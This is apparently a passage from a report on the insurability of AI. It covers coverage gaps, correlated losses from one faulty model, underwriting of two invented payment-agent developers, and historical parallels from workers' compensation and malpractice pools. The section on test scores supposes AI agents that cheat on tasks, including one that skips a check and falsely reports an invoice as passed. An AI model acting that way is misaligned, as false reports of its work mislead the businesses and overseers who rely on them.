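These counts are upper bounds. The coders accepted a threat as covered if an insurer's publicity named it, even though the contract might add conditions or a low limit. Every threat also counts equally, however much it would cost. A companion paper matched the same threats to 3,054 public AI incidents. Insurers advertised seven products as covering model drift, in which accuracy declines as the world changes, but the incidents included no case of it. They advertised only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents.

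*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and policy forms filed by licensed insurers. The filings showed whether insurers excluded AI, amended their policies for it, covered it expressly or did not mention it. The report also found a mismatch between the incidents, which were dominated by misinformation, and the lawsuits, which clustered around intellectual property. A chatbot may invent facts every day without costing its insurer anything, while a single copyright suit can cost millions. An insurer that set prices by counting incidents would therefore charge the highest premiums to the wrong developers.

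RAND describes the market as fragmented, and filings from licensed insurers show only part of it. Leung and colleagues note that several AI policies are sold in the surplus-lines market, where insurers can offer unusual cover without the usual state licence. Customers generally have less protection if one of these insurers fails.

The wording of AI policies can also leave gaps in coverage. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that replaced that model might be uninsured until its insurer agreed to the new one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems, which the policyholder can't explain. Anthropic tells investors that developers can't fully control any given output of their models, so a frontier developer could pay premiums for years and then find that the exclusion applied to its main product.

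### When one faulty model causes many claims

Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to AI Central. He worries more about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 300 businesses, and 100 of them run their agents on the same model. If a faulty update to that model leads all 100 to claim the full amount, the insurer owes $1 billion.

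Insurers can't reduce this exposure by selling in many regions, as they can with hurricanes. Leung and colleagues add that a model failure, unlike a storm, has no obvious scale for measuring its strength. A contract can promise to pay when wind passes a certain speed, but it is much harder to define how bad a software update must be to trigger payment. They found no public product that covers this kind of loss across many insurers' customers.

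RAND identified five ways AI could cause such accumulated losses across different kinds of insurance. For example, a single faulty agent could lead to a cyber claim at a bank, a negligence claim at an accounting firm and a lawsuit against the directors of both. An insurer that sold all these policies might keep each within its own limit and still be far too exposed to one model.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers until insurers can model those losses better. This keeps insurers solvent, but it leaves companies that build on someone else's model without cover for a common cause of large losses. Those companies would then have to recover their losses from the provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already promise to reimburse customers for some legal claims, but Leung and colleagues consider these promises narrow. They say providers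 won't accept open-ended responsibility for every product built on their models.

### Who lacks cover, and why

Frontier developers lack cover for their largest risks mainly because nobody sells enough of it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". At $50 million per insurer, a developer would need 20 insurers to get $1 billion of cover and 400 to get $20 billion.

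Anthropic similarly warned in its share offering documents, as quoted by National Law Review, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover. It also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Both warnings may be overstated, since Lewin-Smith has a product to sell and companies list risks liberally in share offerings to protect themselves from later lawsuits. But Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, also reports that insurers have balked at covering multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts fear.

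Capacity matters most for companies that couldn't pay on their own. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed Trout's $20 billion test in 2025 and still pass it, since each made more than $50 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year. Trout was more doubtful about the start-ups, but Anthropic's position is changing. Its share offering could be the largest ever and had reportedly drawn orders for six times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law. Saudi Aramco raised more than $25 billion in 2019, so a record offering would bring in more than the $20 billion in Trout's test. OpenAI also plans an offering.

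Raising money can also increase what a developer would pay for insurance, because it then has more to lose. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $20 billion judgment, so the fair premium for full cover is $100 million. With $5 billion in assets, its own expected loss is only $25 million a year. If it will pay up to 1.5 times that, or $37.5 million, it turns the policy down. Once a share sale raises its assets to $25 billion, its expected loss is the full $100 million and it would pay up to $150 million. The obstacle is then insurers' capacity to provide $20 billion of cover rather than the price.

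The money may not last, because developers spend heavily on computing power. A company could also sell more shares to pay a judgment, but it would find it harder to attract buyers after causing a catastrophe. And $20 billion may be too low a figure for this test. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies face potential liabilities of tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from alarm, but a developer with $25 billion could pay only a quarter of a $100 billion judgment.

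The richest companies can insure themselves. Trout says Google and Microsoft already do so through pure captives. For Google, a captive mostly formalises an arrangement to cover losses that the company could pay for anyway. Trout expects large AI companies to use captives for catastrophic risks if insurers exclude them, while smaller competitors go uninsured or pay exorbitant premiums. Companies that use captives also lose most of the outside scrutiny that insurance can bring.

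Smaller developers can already buy cover for more ordinary claims, such as a $5 million lawsuit over a faulty product. Businesses that only use AI are more likely to lose cover through an exclusion. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no licensed insurer selling building contractors a separate policy to replace the excluded cover. A contractor with such an exclusion can't get the cover back by offering to pay more or by supervising its AI more carefully.

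These accounts concern the size or type of the risk, and none describes a developer that insurers turned away for being careless. An insurer can price out the most dangerous developer only if it can tell that developer apart from the others, and most insurers can't do that yet.

### How an underwriter would rate a developer

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept an applicant and at what price. Trout and colleagues would have the underwriter start from how much a developer's customers use its system, then adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the sector that uses it and its scores in performance tests. This example applies that method to two invented developers, Northgate and Quickpay, whose agents pay suppliers' invoices. Each agent makes 10 million payments a year, and the insurer expects one $200,000 claim per million payments.

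| Step | Northgate | Quickpay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 claims at $200,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Sector: shops (× 1) or hospitals (× 1.5) | $2 million | $3 million |
| Safeguards: a person approves large payments (× 0.5) or nobody does (× 1) | $1 million | $3 million |
| Test results: good (× 0.8) or poor (× 1.4) | $0.8 million | $4.2 million |

The insurer would add expenses and the other parts of a premium to these expected losses. Based on usage alone, the two developers would have the same expected losses, but after all the adjustments Quickpay's are more than five times Northgate's. If Quickpay started requiring a person to approve large payments, its expected losses would fall by half, to $2.1 million.

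Underwriters need evidence for each adjustment, so they now ask for records of bias tests, procedures for human review, evaluation results and model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Outsiders can check some of these. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use audits against published standards, hire specialists to attack the system in tests, and ask model providers for data on how much a customer uses their models.

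Without such arrangements, insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't price adverse selection or moral hazard. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI.

Help Net Security explains that an insurer may treat a customer's statements about its safeguards as warranties, and refuse a claim if they turn out to be untrue. If Quickpay said that a person approved every payment over $10,000, and its staff later switched off the check to save time, its insurer might refuse to pay for the resulting accident, leaving the victims no better off than if Quickpay had never bought a policy.

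### Why a test score is not a loss rate

Performance tests appeal to insurers because insurers can use them without waiting years for accidents. The tests can also show differences between models from the same company. Suppose a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks finds that one company's larger model cheats in 8% of runs and its smaller model in 60%. An insurer that charged one rate for every product built on that company's models would miss this more than sevenfold difference.

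The insurer can't treat these percentages as claim rates when it sets a premium. If Northgate's agent ran on the larger model and 8% of its 10 million yearly payments led to a claim, the insurer would face 800,000 claims a year instead of ten. Most cheating probably costs nobody anything. An agent that skips a check and reports that the invoice passed has cheated, but the invoice may still be correct. Even when the agent pays the wrong supplier, a human reviewer may catch the mistake or the bank may recover the money. An insurer pays only when there is harm, someone makes a claim, and the policyholder is liable.

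Insurers also can't convert differences in models' test results directly into differences in price. A model that rarely cheats can cause huge losses if its users let it move millions of dollars unsupervised, while one that cheats more often may cause little loss if it only summarises meetings. No set of test scenarios can represent every use, and developers may replace a model before the policy expires.

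Insurers would have to compare developers' test scores with their later claims to turn the scores into prices. They could collect about 2,000 small claims a year from 200 developers like Northgate and Quickpay, which would be enough to find out whether poor scores predict losses. But they might wait decades for a single $10 billion accident. Test scores are therefore likely to improve prices for everyday mistakes much sooner than for catastrophes.

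### What cyber insurers learned to price

Schwarcz and Wolff, an insurance law scholar and a cybersecurity policy scholar, doubt that AI insurers will ever do what the last two rows of that table describe. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this didn't happen. Most cyber insurers still set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security often pays no less.

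They blame several causes. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details. A company could truthfully report that it used two-step logins while leaving some old accounts without them. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers to competitors. Insurers' claims files were also incomplete, because the lawyers who managed investigations sometimes kept findings out of the record to protect clients from lawsuits. Insurers didn't foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

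Most of this applies to AI, and Schwarcz and Wolff think the safety of AI systems is even harder to judge. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For other risks, they expect crude prices that keep insurers solvent but do little for safety, and they would rely instead on regulation, including mandatory incident reports, audits and tests.

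If the insurer rates the two invented developers only by usage and sector, Northgate pays $2 million for its expected losses and Quickpay pays $3 million. The total is still $5 million, so the insurer doesn't lose money. But Northgate pays $1.2 million of Quickpay's expected losses, and Quickpay saves nothing on its premium by adding a human reviewer. Northgate also has a reason to leave for any insurer that will look at its test results.

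Trout replies that even crude prices restrain how much risk developers take. If Quickpay increases its payments from 10 million to 20 million, its charge for expected losses rises from $3 million to $6 million, even if the insurer knows nothing about its safeguards. Across the industry, premiums would make developers pay in advance for some of the harm they might cause. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that company size, scale of use and sector predict total losses well enough.

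The argument works only if usage is a reasonable guide to danger. Twice as many invoice payments probably mean twice as many mistakes. But a catastrophe could come from a single dangerous model that a developer is still testing and hasn't sold to anyone, and a premium based on sales would barely reflect that risk.

Trout also thinks Schwarcz and Wolff's picture of cyber insurance is out of date. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed to demand certain protections, such as two-step logins. AI insurers could likewise run tests all year and refuse to cover developers that didn't meet a safety standard. Testing an AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power station. But AI systems are updated so often that they need continuous testing, and the updates also make it hard to find safeguards that will still work in two years.

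Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and would gain from the growth that Trout recommends. Trout finished the underlying research before joining AIUC, which didn't fund it. The two sides also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Trout accepts that insurance won't improve safety without help from public policy, and both favour laws that make developers disclose safety information.

An insurer can require precautions that its premiums are too crude to reward. If it won't sell Quickpay a policy unless a human approves large payments, Quickpay has to add that check to get cover, even though doing so wouldn't lower its premium. Quickpay may instead decide that the check is too expensive and go without insurance. Unless the law or its customers require cover, it can keep making 10 million payments a year with nobody approving the large ones.

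## Workplace accident insurance grouped by industry

In nineteenth-century Britain, many workers belonged to friendly societies, clubs whose members paid regular dues and could draw money for sickness or a funeral. There were about 32,000 in the 1870s, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *What were friendly societies?*. These societies had to decide how to treat high-risk members. Hearts of Oak, one of the largest, refused workers from a long list of trades and from any other occupation its committee thought "dangerous or injurious to health".

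American fraternal orders, social clubs that also insured their members' lives, had other ways to limit this risk. Woodmen of the World barred some occupations but admitted people in other hazardous jobs, including some mine workers, at higher dues, according to by-laws quoted by Hall Approved, a legal website. Members who moved into such a job had to tell the order's clerk and start paying the higher dues. The Arkansas Supreme Court held in *Sovereign Camp Woodmen of the World v. Arthur* (1920) that a member who failed to do this lost cover automatically. A rival order kept such members but had a clause, much like today's AI exclusions, that ruled out payment if the new job killed them, as Hall Approved's *Modern Woodmen of America v. Talbot* (1906) shows.

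Workers in dangerous trades could also insure one another. Coal miners in Northumberland, Durham and the West Riding of Yorkshire had their own relief funds. German miners had the Knappschaften, funds dating back to the Middle Ages. Membership was compulsory, and mine owners shared the cost (Jopp, 2010). In the United States, Missouri's insurance law made an exception for societies that admitted only people in similar crafts or hazardous occupations, according to the Missouri Attorney General (1939).

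A miners' fund accepts all miners, but a single accident can leave it with many claims. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) recounts that a shaft collapse at one Saxon coal mine killed 101 people in 1867. The local funds paid medical bills and disability pensions, but many people thought the pensions inadequate. German workers outside mining had no comparable protection.

### Germany's compulsory associations

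Germany's accident insurance law, adopted on 6 July 1884, was the first of its kind in the world, according to DGUV's *Brief History*, an account by the country's accident insurers. Firms in mining, manufacturing and several other industries had to join a Berufsgenossenschaft, a mutual insurer for firms in related trades. Injured workers no longer had to prove that their employer was at fault, but they gave up the right to sue. A permanently disabled worker received a pension of two-thirds of their last wage. By 1914, the system had 68 associations and insured 9.2 million workers.

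Each association sorted its members' plants into danger classes and gave each class a risk figure, which was supposed to reflect the cost of its past accidents. A firm's contribution depended on its wages and its risk figure:

contribution = association's costs that year × (firm's wages × its risk figure) ÷ (the total of wages × risk figure for all members)

The risk figures below come from the smelting and rolling mill association of Rhineland-Westphalia in 1886, but the three firms are invented. Each pays 400,000 marks a year in wages, and together they must cover costs of 19,000 marks.

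| Firm | Risk figure | Wages × risk figure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lime works | 25 | 10 million | 2,500 marks |
| Rolling mill | 65 | 26 million | 6,500 marks |
| Bridge builder | 100 | 40 million | 10,000 marks |

These contributions come to about 1.6% of wages, which is what the average German association collected in practice.

The bridge builder pays four times as much as the lime works, but no firm pays the full cost of its own accidents. If an accident at the rolling mill costs 1,000 marks, the mill pays 342. The real iron and steel associations averaged about 6,000 establishments each in 1914, so a typical establishment would have paid about a sixth of a mark for a 1,000-mark accident.

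A run of accidents could eventually raise the risk figure for the whole class. But associations revised these figures only every three to five years, and from 1896 the regulator made them use all their accident records since the system began. The smelting association complained in 1915 that its figures did not reflect electricity, new machines or its own success in preventing accidents.

In Guinnane and Streb's model, sharing accident costs among firms weakens each firm's incentive to prevent accidents, as it did in the flat-premium pool of 30 developers. If 50 firms share costs equally, a machine guard that costs 1,000 marks and prevents 3,000 marks' worth of injuries saves its owner only 60 marks, so the owner won't buy it.

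The law let associations charge a dangerous firm more than the rest of its class, or a safe firm less, but they rarely used this power. The board of the northwestern iron and steel association explained in 1914 that discounts would prompt a large number of applications and cause dissatisfaction. German associations now adjust each company's contributions for its own accidents, according to Forschungstauchen Deutschland's *The German Statutory Accident Insurance Association*.

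### Firms and industries that others did not want to pay for

Associations tried to get rid of dangerous firms even though membership was compulsory. In 1889, a south German metalworking association tried to exclude Lorenz, a company that filled metal cartridges with gunpowder, arguing that it belonged with the chemical industry. As Guinnane and Streb point out, an association that could price every risk correctly would have had no reason to exclude a dangerous firm.

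Members could also vote to overcharge a small group. In 1909, the southwestern iron association proposed a risk figure of 23 for firms that operated steam rollers, although their accident record justified about 15. The operators lost the vote and appealed to the regulator, which persuaded the association to accept 16. Other mistakes favoured the more dangerous firms. In 1897, the smelting association gave gun drillers and non-iron smelters the same risk figure of 35, even though its own statistics showed 56 for the drillers and 25 for the smelters.

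The 1884 law gave each industry its own associations, which kept safer industries from subsidizing dangerous ones. Some iron and steel producers had wanted a national system that would shift part of their costs to industries such as textiles, according to research by Isabela Mares that Guinnane and Streb cite. In 1914, iron and steel had 9.9 reported accidents per 1,000 workers, construction had 18.1 and textiles had 2.5. Differences in what these industries paid closely followed differences in their accident rates. One contemporary writer reported that a construction association in Hannover paid about 10% of its wage bill in 1898, but that is far higher than any figure in Guinnane and Streb's data.

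Associations also paid each year's bills out of that year's contributions, which was a problem for industries with few solvent firms. If the bridge builder in the example goes bankrupt while the association still owes 19,000 marks a year in pensions for old injuries, the lime works' contribution rises from 2,500 to 5,278 marks and the rolling mill's from 6,500 to 13,722. The injured workers still get their pensions, but the higher bills could bankrupt the remaining firms too. The 1884 system had no way to pass any of this cost to the textile mills. Its main protection was the size of the associations, which Guinnane and Streb conclude were large and financially solid enough to compensate workers reliably.

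### How American insurers set rates

American states began setting up workers' compensation systems in the 1910s. As in Germany, an injured worker receives fixed benefits regardless of fault and gives up the right to sue, but most employers buy their coverage from an insurance company. More than a third of the state systems were still voluntary in the early 1970s, and today only Texas lets private employers in general opt out. Cabral, Cui and Dworsky (2019) report in *The Demand for Insurance and Rationale for a Mandate* that about 20% of workers in Texas had no coverage in 2014, compared with 1.4% in other states. They estimate that a 1% rise in premiums reduces coverage in Texas by about 0.3%. They found no evidence of adverse selection, so the employers who opted out don't seem to have been particularly safe.

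An insurer starts with the employer's risk class, one of several hundred in a typical state. A rating bureau, which collects data from all the insurers in a state, estimates what claims in each class will cost per $100 of wages. In many states, each insurer then multiplies this figure to cover its own expenses, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *Influential Features in the Workers' Compensation System* (2025) explains. If the bureau's figure for bakeries is $1.60 and an insurer multiplies it by 1.5, a bakery with $1 million in wages would pay $24,000 a year.

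Experience rating then adjusts this price by comparing the bakery's past claims with the average for its class. A bad record might multiply the price by 1.25, to $30,000, and a good one might multiply it by 0.8, to $19,200. Most states exempt small employers from this adjustment, so a small bakery with a careless owner pays the same rate as one with a careful owner.

Now suppose the insurer expects the careless bakery to cost it $50,000 a year. The rating rules cap the bakery's premium at $30,000, so the insurer turns it away. Siegelman found it odd that insurers refuse bad risks instead of charging them more, but this insurer isn't allowed to charge more. Insurers also refuse employers that are too small to be worth the paperwork.

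The bakery still has to buy cover, so most states provide a residual market for employers that insurers refuse. In some, a state fund accepts every employer. Others have an assigned-risk plan, which gives each refused employer to an insurer. That insurer may know little about the employer's business or face a catastrophic loss, so many insurers share the profits and losses through a reinsurance pool, as PropertyCasualty360's *The Latest Word On WC Residual Markets* (2003) describes. If the pool loses money, they divide the loss in proportion to the premiums they collect from their ordinary customers.

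### The residual market's growth and deficits

In the late 1980s, medical inflation and more frequent, longer claims raised the cost of workers' compensation by 10% to 15% a year. Regulators often refused to let premiums keep up, so insurers turned away employers they would once have accepted. These employers ended up in the residual market, where regulators also held prices down. *The Workers' Compensation System* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2000) describes most assigned-risk pools of the period as operating essentially like insolvent insurance companies.

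North Carolina's pool covered 23,881 companies in 1991, according to *Growing pain*. That was 21.2% of businesses that didn't insure themselves, up from 12.6% five years earlier. The pool charged 8% more than private insurers and still fell 18% short of breaking even. In the District of Columbia, insurers asked in 1992 for a 26.2% increase in residual-market rates for most industries, according to the D.C. Insurance Administration's *National Council on Compensation Insurance 1992 Rate Filing*. North Carolina's pool must have included many ordinary companies, because it covered about a fifth of those that didn't insure themselves, and some employers chose it because it was cheap.

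At its peak, the residual market collected close to 25% of all premiums in states with assigned-risk plans, and its yearly losses exceeded 10% of the premiums in the ordinary market, so the pools lost at least 30 cents on every dollar they collected. The next table shows how the burden on ordinary customers grows if the loss per dollar stays the same as the pool expands.

| Pool's share of all premiums | Pool's loss per $100 of all premiums | Levy on each $1 of ordinary premiums |
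|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.50 | 1.6 cents |
| 25% | $7.50 | 10 cents |
| 50% | $15 | 30 cents |
| 90% | $27 | $2.70 |

Insurers tried to recover the levy from their remaining customers. Safer companies could avoid it by insuring themselves, which left fewer customers to pay. Where regulators wouldn't let insurers pass the levy on, the insurers bore part of it and had another reason to stop selling. The pool's share passed 50% in several states and reached about 90% in Maine in 1989. *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Harrington and Danzon, 2000) describes a virtual collapse of the market in Maine and later in Rhode Island.

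Some states changed who paid for the deficits. For policies sold from 1990 to 1993, New Mexico also charged companies that sold general liability and commercial property insurance. In 1994, Florida replaced its plan with a joint underwriting association whose members, the employers that insurers had refused, had to cover any shortfall. This protected everyone else from the pool's losses but made the refused employers depend on one another's solvency.

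### How the pools shrank again

States made the residual market less attractive in the 1990s. Most raised its prices through surcharges, separate rates or the removal of discounts, and many used a stricter form of experience rating to charge more to employers with bad records. Some pools required larger employers to accept premiums that changed with their claims during the policy. States also reduced an insurer's share of the pool's losses if it took employers out of the pool.

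Alabama went further in 1998. An employer could enter the pool only after being refused coverage by an insurer that had agreed to help move employers out of it. Competition had already shrunk the pool dramatically, but 90% of the remaining employers left in the first year, so most of them must have been insurable.

Nine states replaced their plans with state funds or with private insurers that took on the risk. Many states also cut benefits or limited medical costs, and the rating organisations estimated that reforms passed between 1991 and 1996 saved $3.6 billion a year. As costs fell, insurers competed for employers they had recently refused. The available figures don't separate the effect of higher pool prices from that of cheaper claims.

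The residual market shrank from more than $4 billion in premiums in the early 1990s to about $500 million in 2001, and its market share fell from 25% to 5%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Comp Residual Market Gains Analyzed* (2002). It was already growing again by then, and had 7% of the market in 2019, according to PropertyCasualty360's *COVID's impact on the residual workers' comp market* (2021). But its losses have become much easier to cover. The pools run by the largest rating organisation expected to lose $47 million on $790 million of premiums for 2020, or about 6 cents per dollar of premium, according to WorkCompCentral's *Comp Residual Market Premium, Share Decline in 2020* (2021).

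### Did experience rating prevent injuries?

An employer can improve its claims record by preventing injuries, but also by challenging claims, discouraging workers from making them, or bringing injured people back to work sooner. Lower insurance costs therefore don't prove that a workplace has become safer.

If a regulator cuts the careless bakery's basic premium from $24,000 to $12,000, its factor of 1.25 adds only $3,000 to its bill instead of $6,000, which weakens its financial incentive to prevent accidents. Harrington and Danzon compared 24 jurisdictions from 1984 to 1990 and found that claim costs grew faster after regulators had held prices down. *Worker's Compensation Rate Regulation*, a study of eight states between 1985 and 1991, found the same pattern, with a larger effect in the residual market than in the ordinary one.

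A study of eight states between 1985 and 1991 found the same pattern, with a larger effect in the residual market than in the ordinary one.

Both studies measured claim costs rather than injuries. Harrington and Danzon acknowledge that part of their result may come from workers reporting more claims or staying off work longer. They also cite three earlier studies in which experience rating gave employers more reason to control costs, which also leaves open whether injuries changed. The economists John Burton and James Chelius reviewed the conflicting evidence in 1997 and concluded that experience rating had played at least some role in making large firms safer.

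Deaths are better evidence because employers can't easily hide them. Cabral and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Richard Butler compared Texas employers with and without workers' compensation. The two groups had similar death rates, but employers without coverage reported fewer sprains and strains. Reports of minor injuries therefore seem to depend partly on whether there is a policy to claim on.

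In Germany, the rate of fatal accidents fell slowly before 1914, and the rate of other serious accidents fell by about half from the mid-1890s. Guinnane and Streb estimate that having 10% more danger classes reduced deaths by 7.9% and serious injuries by 12.2%, while spending 10% more on safety inspectors and enforcement reduced them by only 1.5% and 1.8%. But the estimates for danger classes are less reliable, because the factors used to isolate cause and effect were probably weak. In a simpler comparison, adding classes had no clear effect, while higher spending on enforcement was still associated with fewer deaths and serious injuries.

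Experience rating probably prevented some injuries at large firms, but this evidence can't show how many. The German results are stronger evidence for inspections, which also reach small firms whose premiums barely change when they have accidents.

### The worst firm and the worst group

Grouping by industry works like a flat premium within each class, so the other firms in a class subsidize the most dangerous one. Narrower classes and experience rating reduce this subsidy. Where insurance is compulsory, the most dangerous firm must then become safer, pay higher premiums, get coverage through the residual market or close.

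The most dangerous group must cover its own costs unless the law brings in money from outside. This hurts its careful members most. Even with an excellent safety record, the bridge builder in the German example would pay four times as much as a careless lime works with the same wage bill. A careful developer in a high-risk AI sector could face the same problem.

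## Doctors' mutuals and last-resort pools for malpractice

In the mid-1970s, many American doctors lost their malpractice insurance, which pays when a patient sues over negligent treatment. Prices had been rising for years. *Trends in Medical Malpractice Insurance, 1970-1985* (Posner, 1986) cites a survey in which the same amount of cover became seven times as expensive for physicians between 1960 and 1972, and ten times as expensive for surgeons. In metropolitan New York, the smallest policy on sale cost physicians an average of $275 in 1965. By 1973, the statewide average was $1,628, according to *Societal Responsibility for Malpractice*.

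Insurers had misjudged how fast malpractice costs were rising. *The Medical Malpractice Crisis of the 1970's* (Robinson, 1986) reports that the number of claims per 100 doctors was growing by more than 12% a year and the average cost of a claim by more than 10%. At those rates, total claim costs double in little more than three years. Because a claim could take up to ten years to mature, insurers were working from old figures. An insurer that based its 1975 prices on 1970 costs, with no allowance for the trend, would have collected about a third of what it needed.

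A recession had also cut insurers' investment income, and malpractice was such a small part of their business that they could easily give it up. Some state regulators refused to allow large price rises, often at the urging of medical societies. Travelers, Hartford and several other large insurers withdrew. One of New York's two largest malpractice insurers left in 1973, which threatened to leave most of the state's doctors without cover, including those with good records (Sloan 2003, *Public Medical Malpractice Insurance*).

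### Doctors found their own insurers

In California, insurers raised rates by more than 300% or left, and thousands of doctors received notice that their policies would not be renewed, according to The Doctors Company's *Our Story*. The Doctors Company is one of nearly 40 insurers that medical societies and other groups of doctors sponsored between 1975 and 1982. The founders of these insurers expected doctors to be better than outsiders at preventing accidents and settling claims fairly.

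A new insurer needs money before it has collected any premiums. Arizona's medical association backed a loan to the state's new doctors' mutual, and a state plan reinsured every policy the mutual sold, according to MICA's *Where It All Began*. Private reinsurance was also easy to buy at the time. A company that covered only doctors in one state could keep the first $200,000 to $500,000 of each loss and pass the rest to reinsurers around the world.

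By the mid-1980s, insurers sponsored by doctors and hospitals collected more than half of the $2 billion in American malpractice premiums. They faced the same rising claims as other insurers, and Posner reports that they had to raise new capital and increase their rates sharply. But the model has lasted, and MagMutual, the country's largest malpractice mutual, had $3.3 billion in assets and insured more than 50,000 healthcare providers and organisations, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

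Many larger hospitals insured themselves. By 1980, between 750 and 1,000 of them had set up funds to pay claims, holding up to $2 billion in total. Posner expected a few to face very large losses they hadn't saved for. He also thought their departure left everyone else with less money for sharing risk. The same could happen in AI if the richest developers rely on their own captive insurers.

### How a joint underwriting association works

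A mutual can turn a doctor away, and the New England states had no doctor-owned insurers. Legislatures in 43 states authorised joint underwriting associations to cover doctors who couldn't buy insurance elsewhere. Many of these associations were short-lived or never opened, and only 13 were active in mid-1985. The table compares the associations' usual rules, as Posner and Sloan describe them, with those in the *South Carolina Code of Laws, Title 38, Chapter 79*.

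| | Usual arrangement | South Carolina since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Most or all liability insurers in the state | Every licensed malpractice insurer, including captives and risk retention groups |
| Who may apply | Doctors and hospitals that can't get cover elsewhere | Any licensed provider, but it must meet the association's standards and owe it no premiums |
| How rates are set | The association proposes them, often under political pressure to keep them low | The association proposes them and the state insurance director approves them; they must cover expected claims |
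| Who pays a deficit | Member insurers, in proportion to their premiums | Malpractice insurers and policyholders pay off the old deficit; the association's own policyholders pay for any new one |

If an association collects $20 million and has to pay out $26 million, the state's insurers cover the $6 million shortfall in proportion to their shares of the ordinary market. Three insurers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $3 million, $1.8 million and $1.2 million. They try to recover this from their own customers, so a low-priced association can grow at the ordinary market's expense, as the workers' compensation pools did. In the 1980s, the associations in Massachusetts and Rhode Island came to dominate their markets, and both were in serious financial trouble.

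A low price also helps dangerous doctors stay in practice. Eric Nordman, an official at the national association of state insurance regulators, told the Star Tribune (*Insurer endures, even after malpractice climate eases*) that these pools end up with "the worst of the worst" once private insurers start competing again. He said one answer was to take such doctors out of practice, but that medical associations might resist. Posner found that very few pools tried to identify dangerous doctors or prevent accidents.

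### South Carolina's deficit and Pennsylvania's surplus

South Carolina's association was supposed to be a backup that, under an earlier state law, would operate when the state declared that malpractice cover was unavailable or couldn't be bought on reasonable terms. It grew to cover 80% of the state's doctors, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Third Time's a Charm*. In 2005 it applied to raise its rates by 12.7%, weeks after the state had capped awards for pain and suffering (Insurance Journal, 2005).

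Despite higher rates, the association and a related state fund for large claims still owed $105 million more than they owned by 2019, according to MagMutual's *South Carolina PolicyOwners and the JUA*. The broker Gallagher, in *South Carolina Medical Malpractice Insurance*, puts the combined deficit at $88 million. MagMutual, which competes with the association, blames the deficit on prices too low to cover claims.

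The legislature merged the two bodies in 2020 and made every malpractice insurer in the state pay 2% to 6% of its premiums towards the old deficit. The levy lasts until the deficit is gone or until the end of 2035. General liability insurers had to contribute too, but those that sold no malpractice cover could then leave the association.

The association's own policyholders pay the same levy plus a second surcharge, which started at 1% in 2021 and rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 10%. In 2021, when the levy was 6%, a doctor with a $20,000 premium paid an extra $1,200 at MagMutual and $1,400 at the association. If the levy is still 6% in 2030, a doctor with the same premium at the association will pay an extra $3,200. The legislature wanted this price difference so that the association would stop competing with private insurers.

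The association must recover any future deficit by raising its own policyholders' rates, much as Florida required employers that insurers had refused to cover their own pool's shortfalls. South Carolina doesn't require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, so those who find the price too high can legally go without it.

Pennsylvania's association, by contrast, charged relatively high prices, with surcharges for past claims and for disciplinary action by licensing boards or hospitals. It built up a surplus of $342 million, and the state demanded at least $200 million of it. A federal appeals court ruled that the association belonged to the state, which could change or abolish it (Carrier Management, 2025). In its 2025 petition for Supreme Court review, the association argued that it was a private body funded by private premiums. Doctors may be reluctant to pay for a large reserve if the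 state can spend it on something else.

### What different specialties pay

Malpractice insurers charge mainly by specialty. In 1972, the standard system had five risk classes, based largely on how much surgery a doctor performed. The second class paid 175% of the lowest rate, and the fourth, which included surgeons, paid 400%. Insurers later divided doctors more finely, and one had 14 classes by 1983.

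Within a class, careful and careless doctors pay similar premiums. Sloan reports that experience rating is less common in malpractice than in car insurance or workers' compensation, even though a few doctors account for much of the losses. Many doctors think malpractice verdicts are haphazard and shouldn't affect their premiums.

Claims are also too rare for insurers to identify most of the dangerous doctors quickly. Suppose that one surgeon in 20 is careless and has a 15% chance of a claim each year, while the rest are careful and have a 5% chance. After five years, 56% of the careless surgeons and 23% of the careful ones have had at least one claim. Because careful surgeons far outnumber careless ones, only about one in nine surgeons with a claim is careless. An insurer that doubled the premium of everyone with a claim would mostly be charging more to careful surgeons who had been unlucky.

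### Whether high premiums drove doctors away

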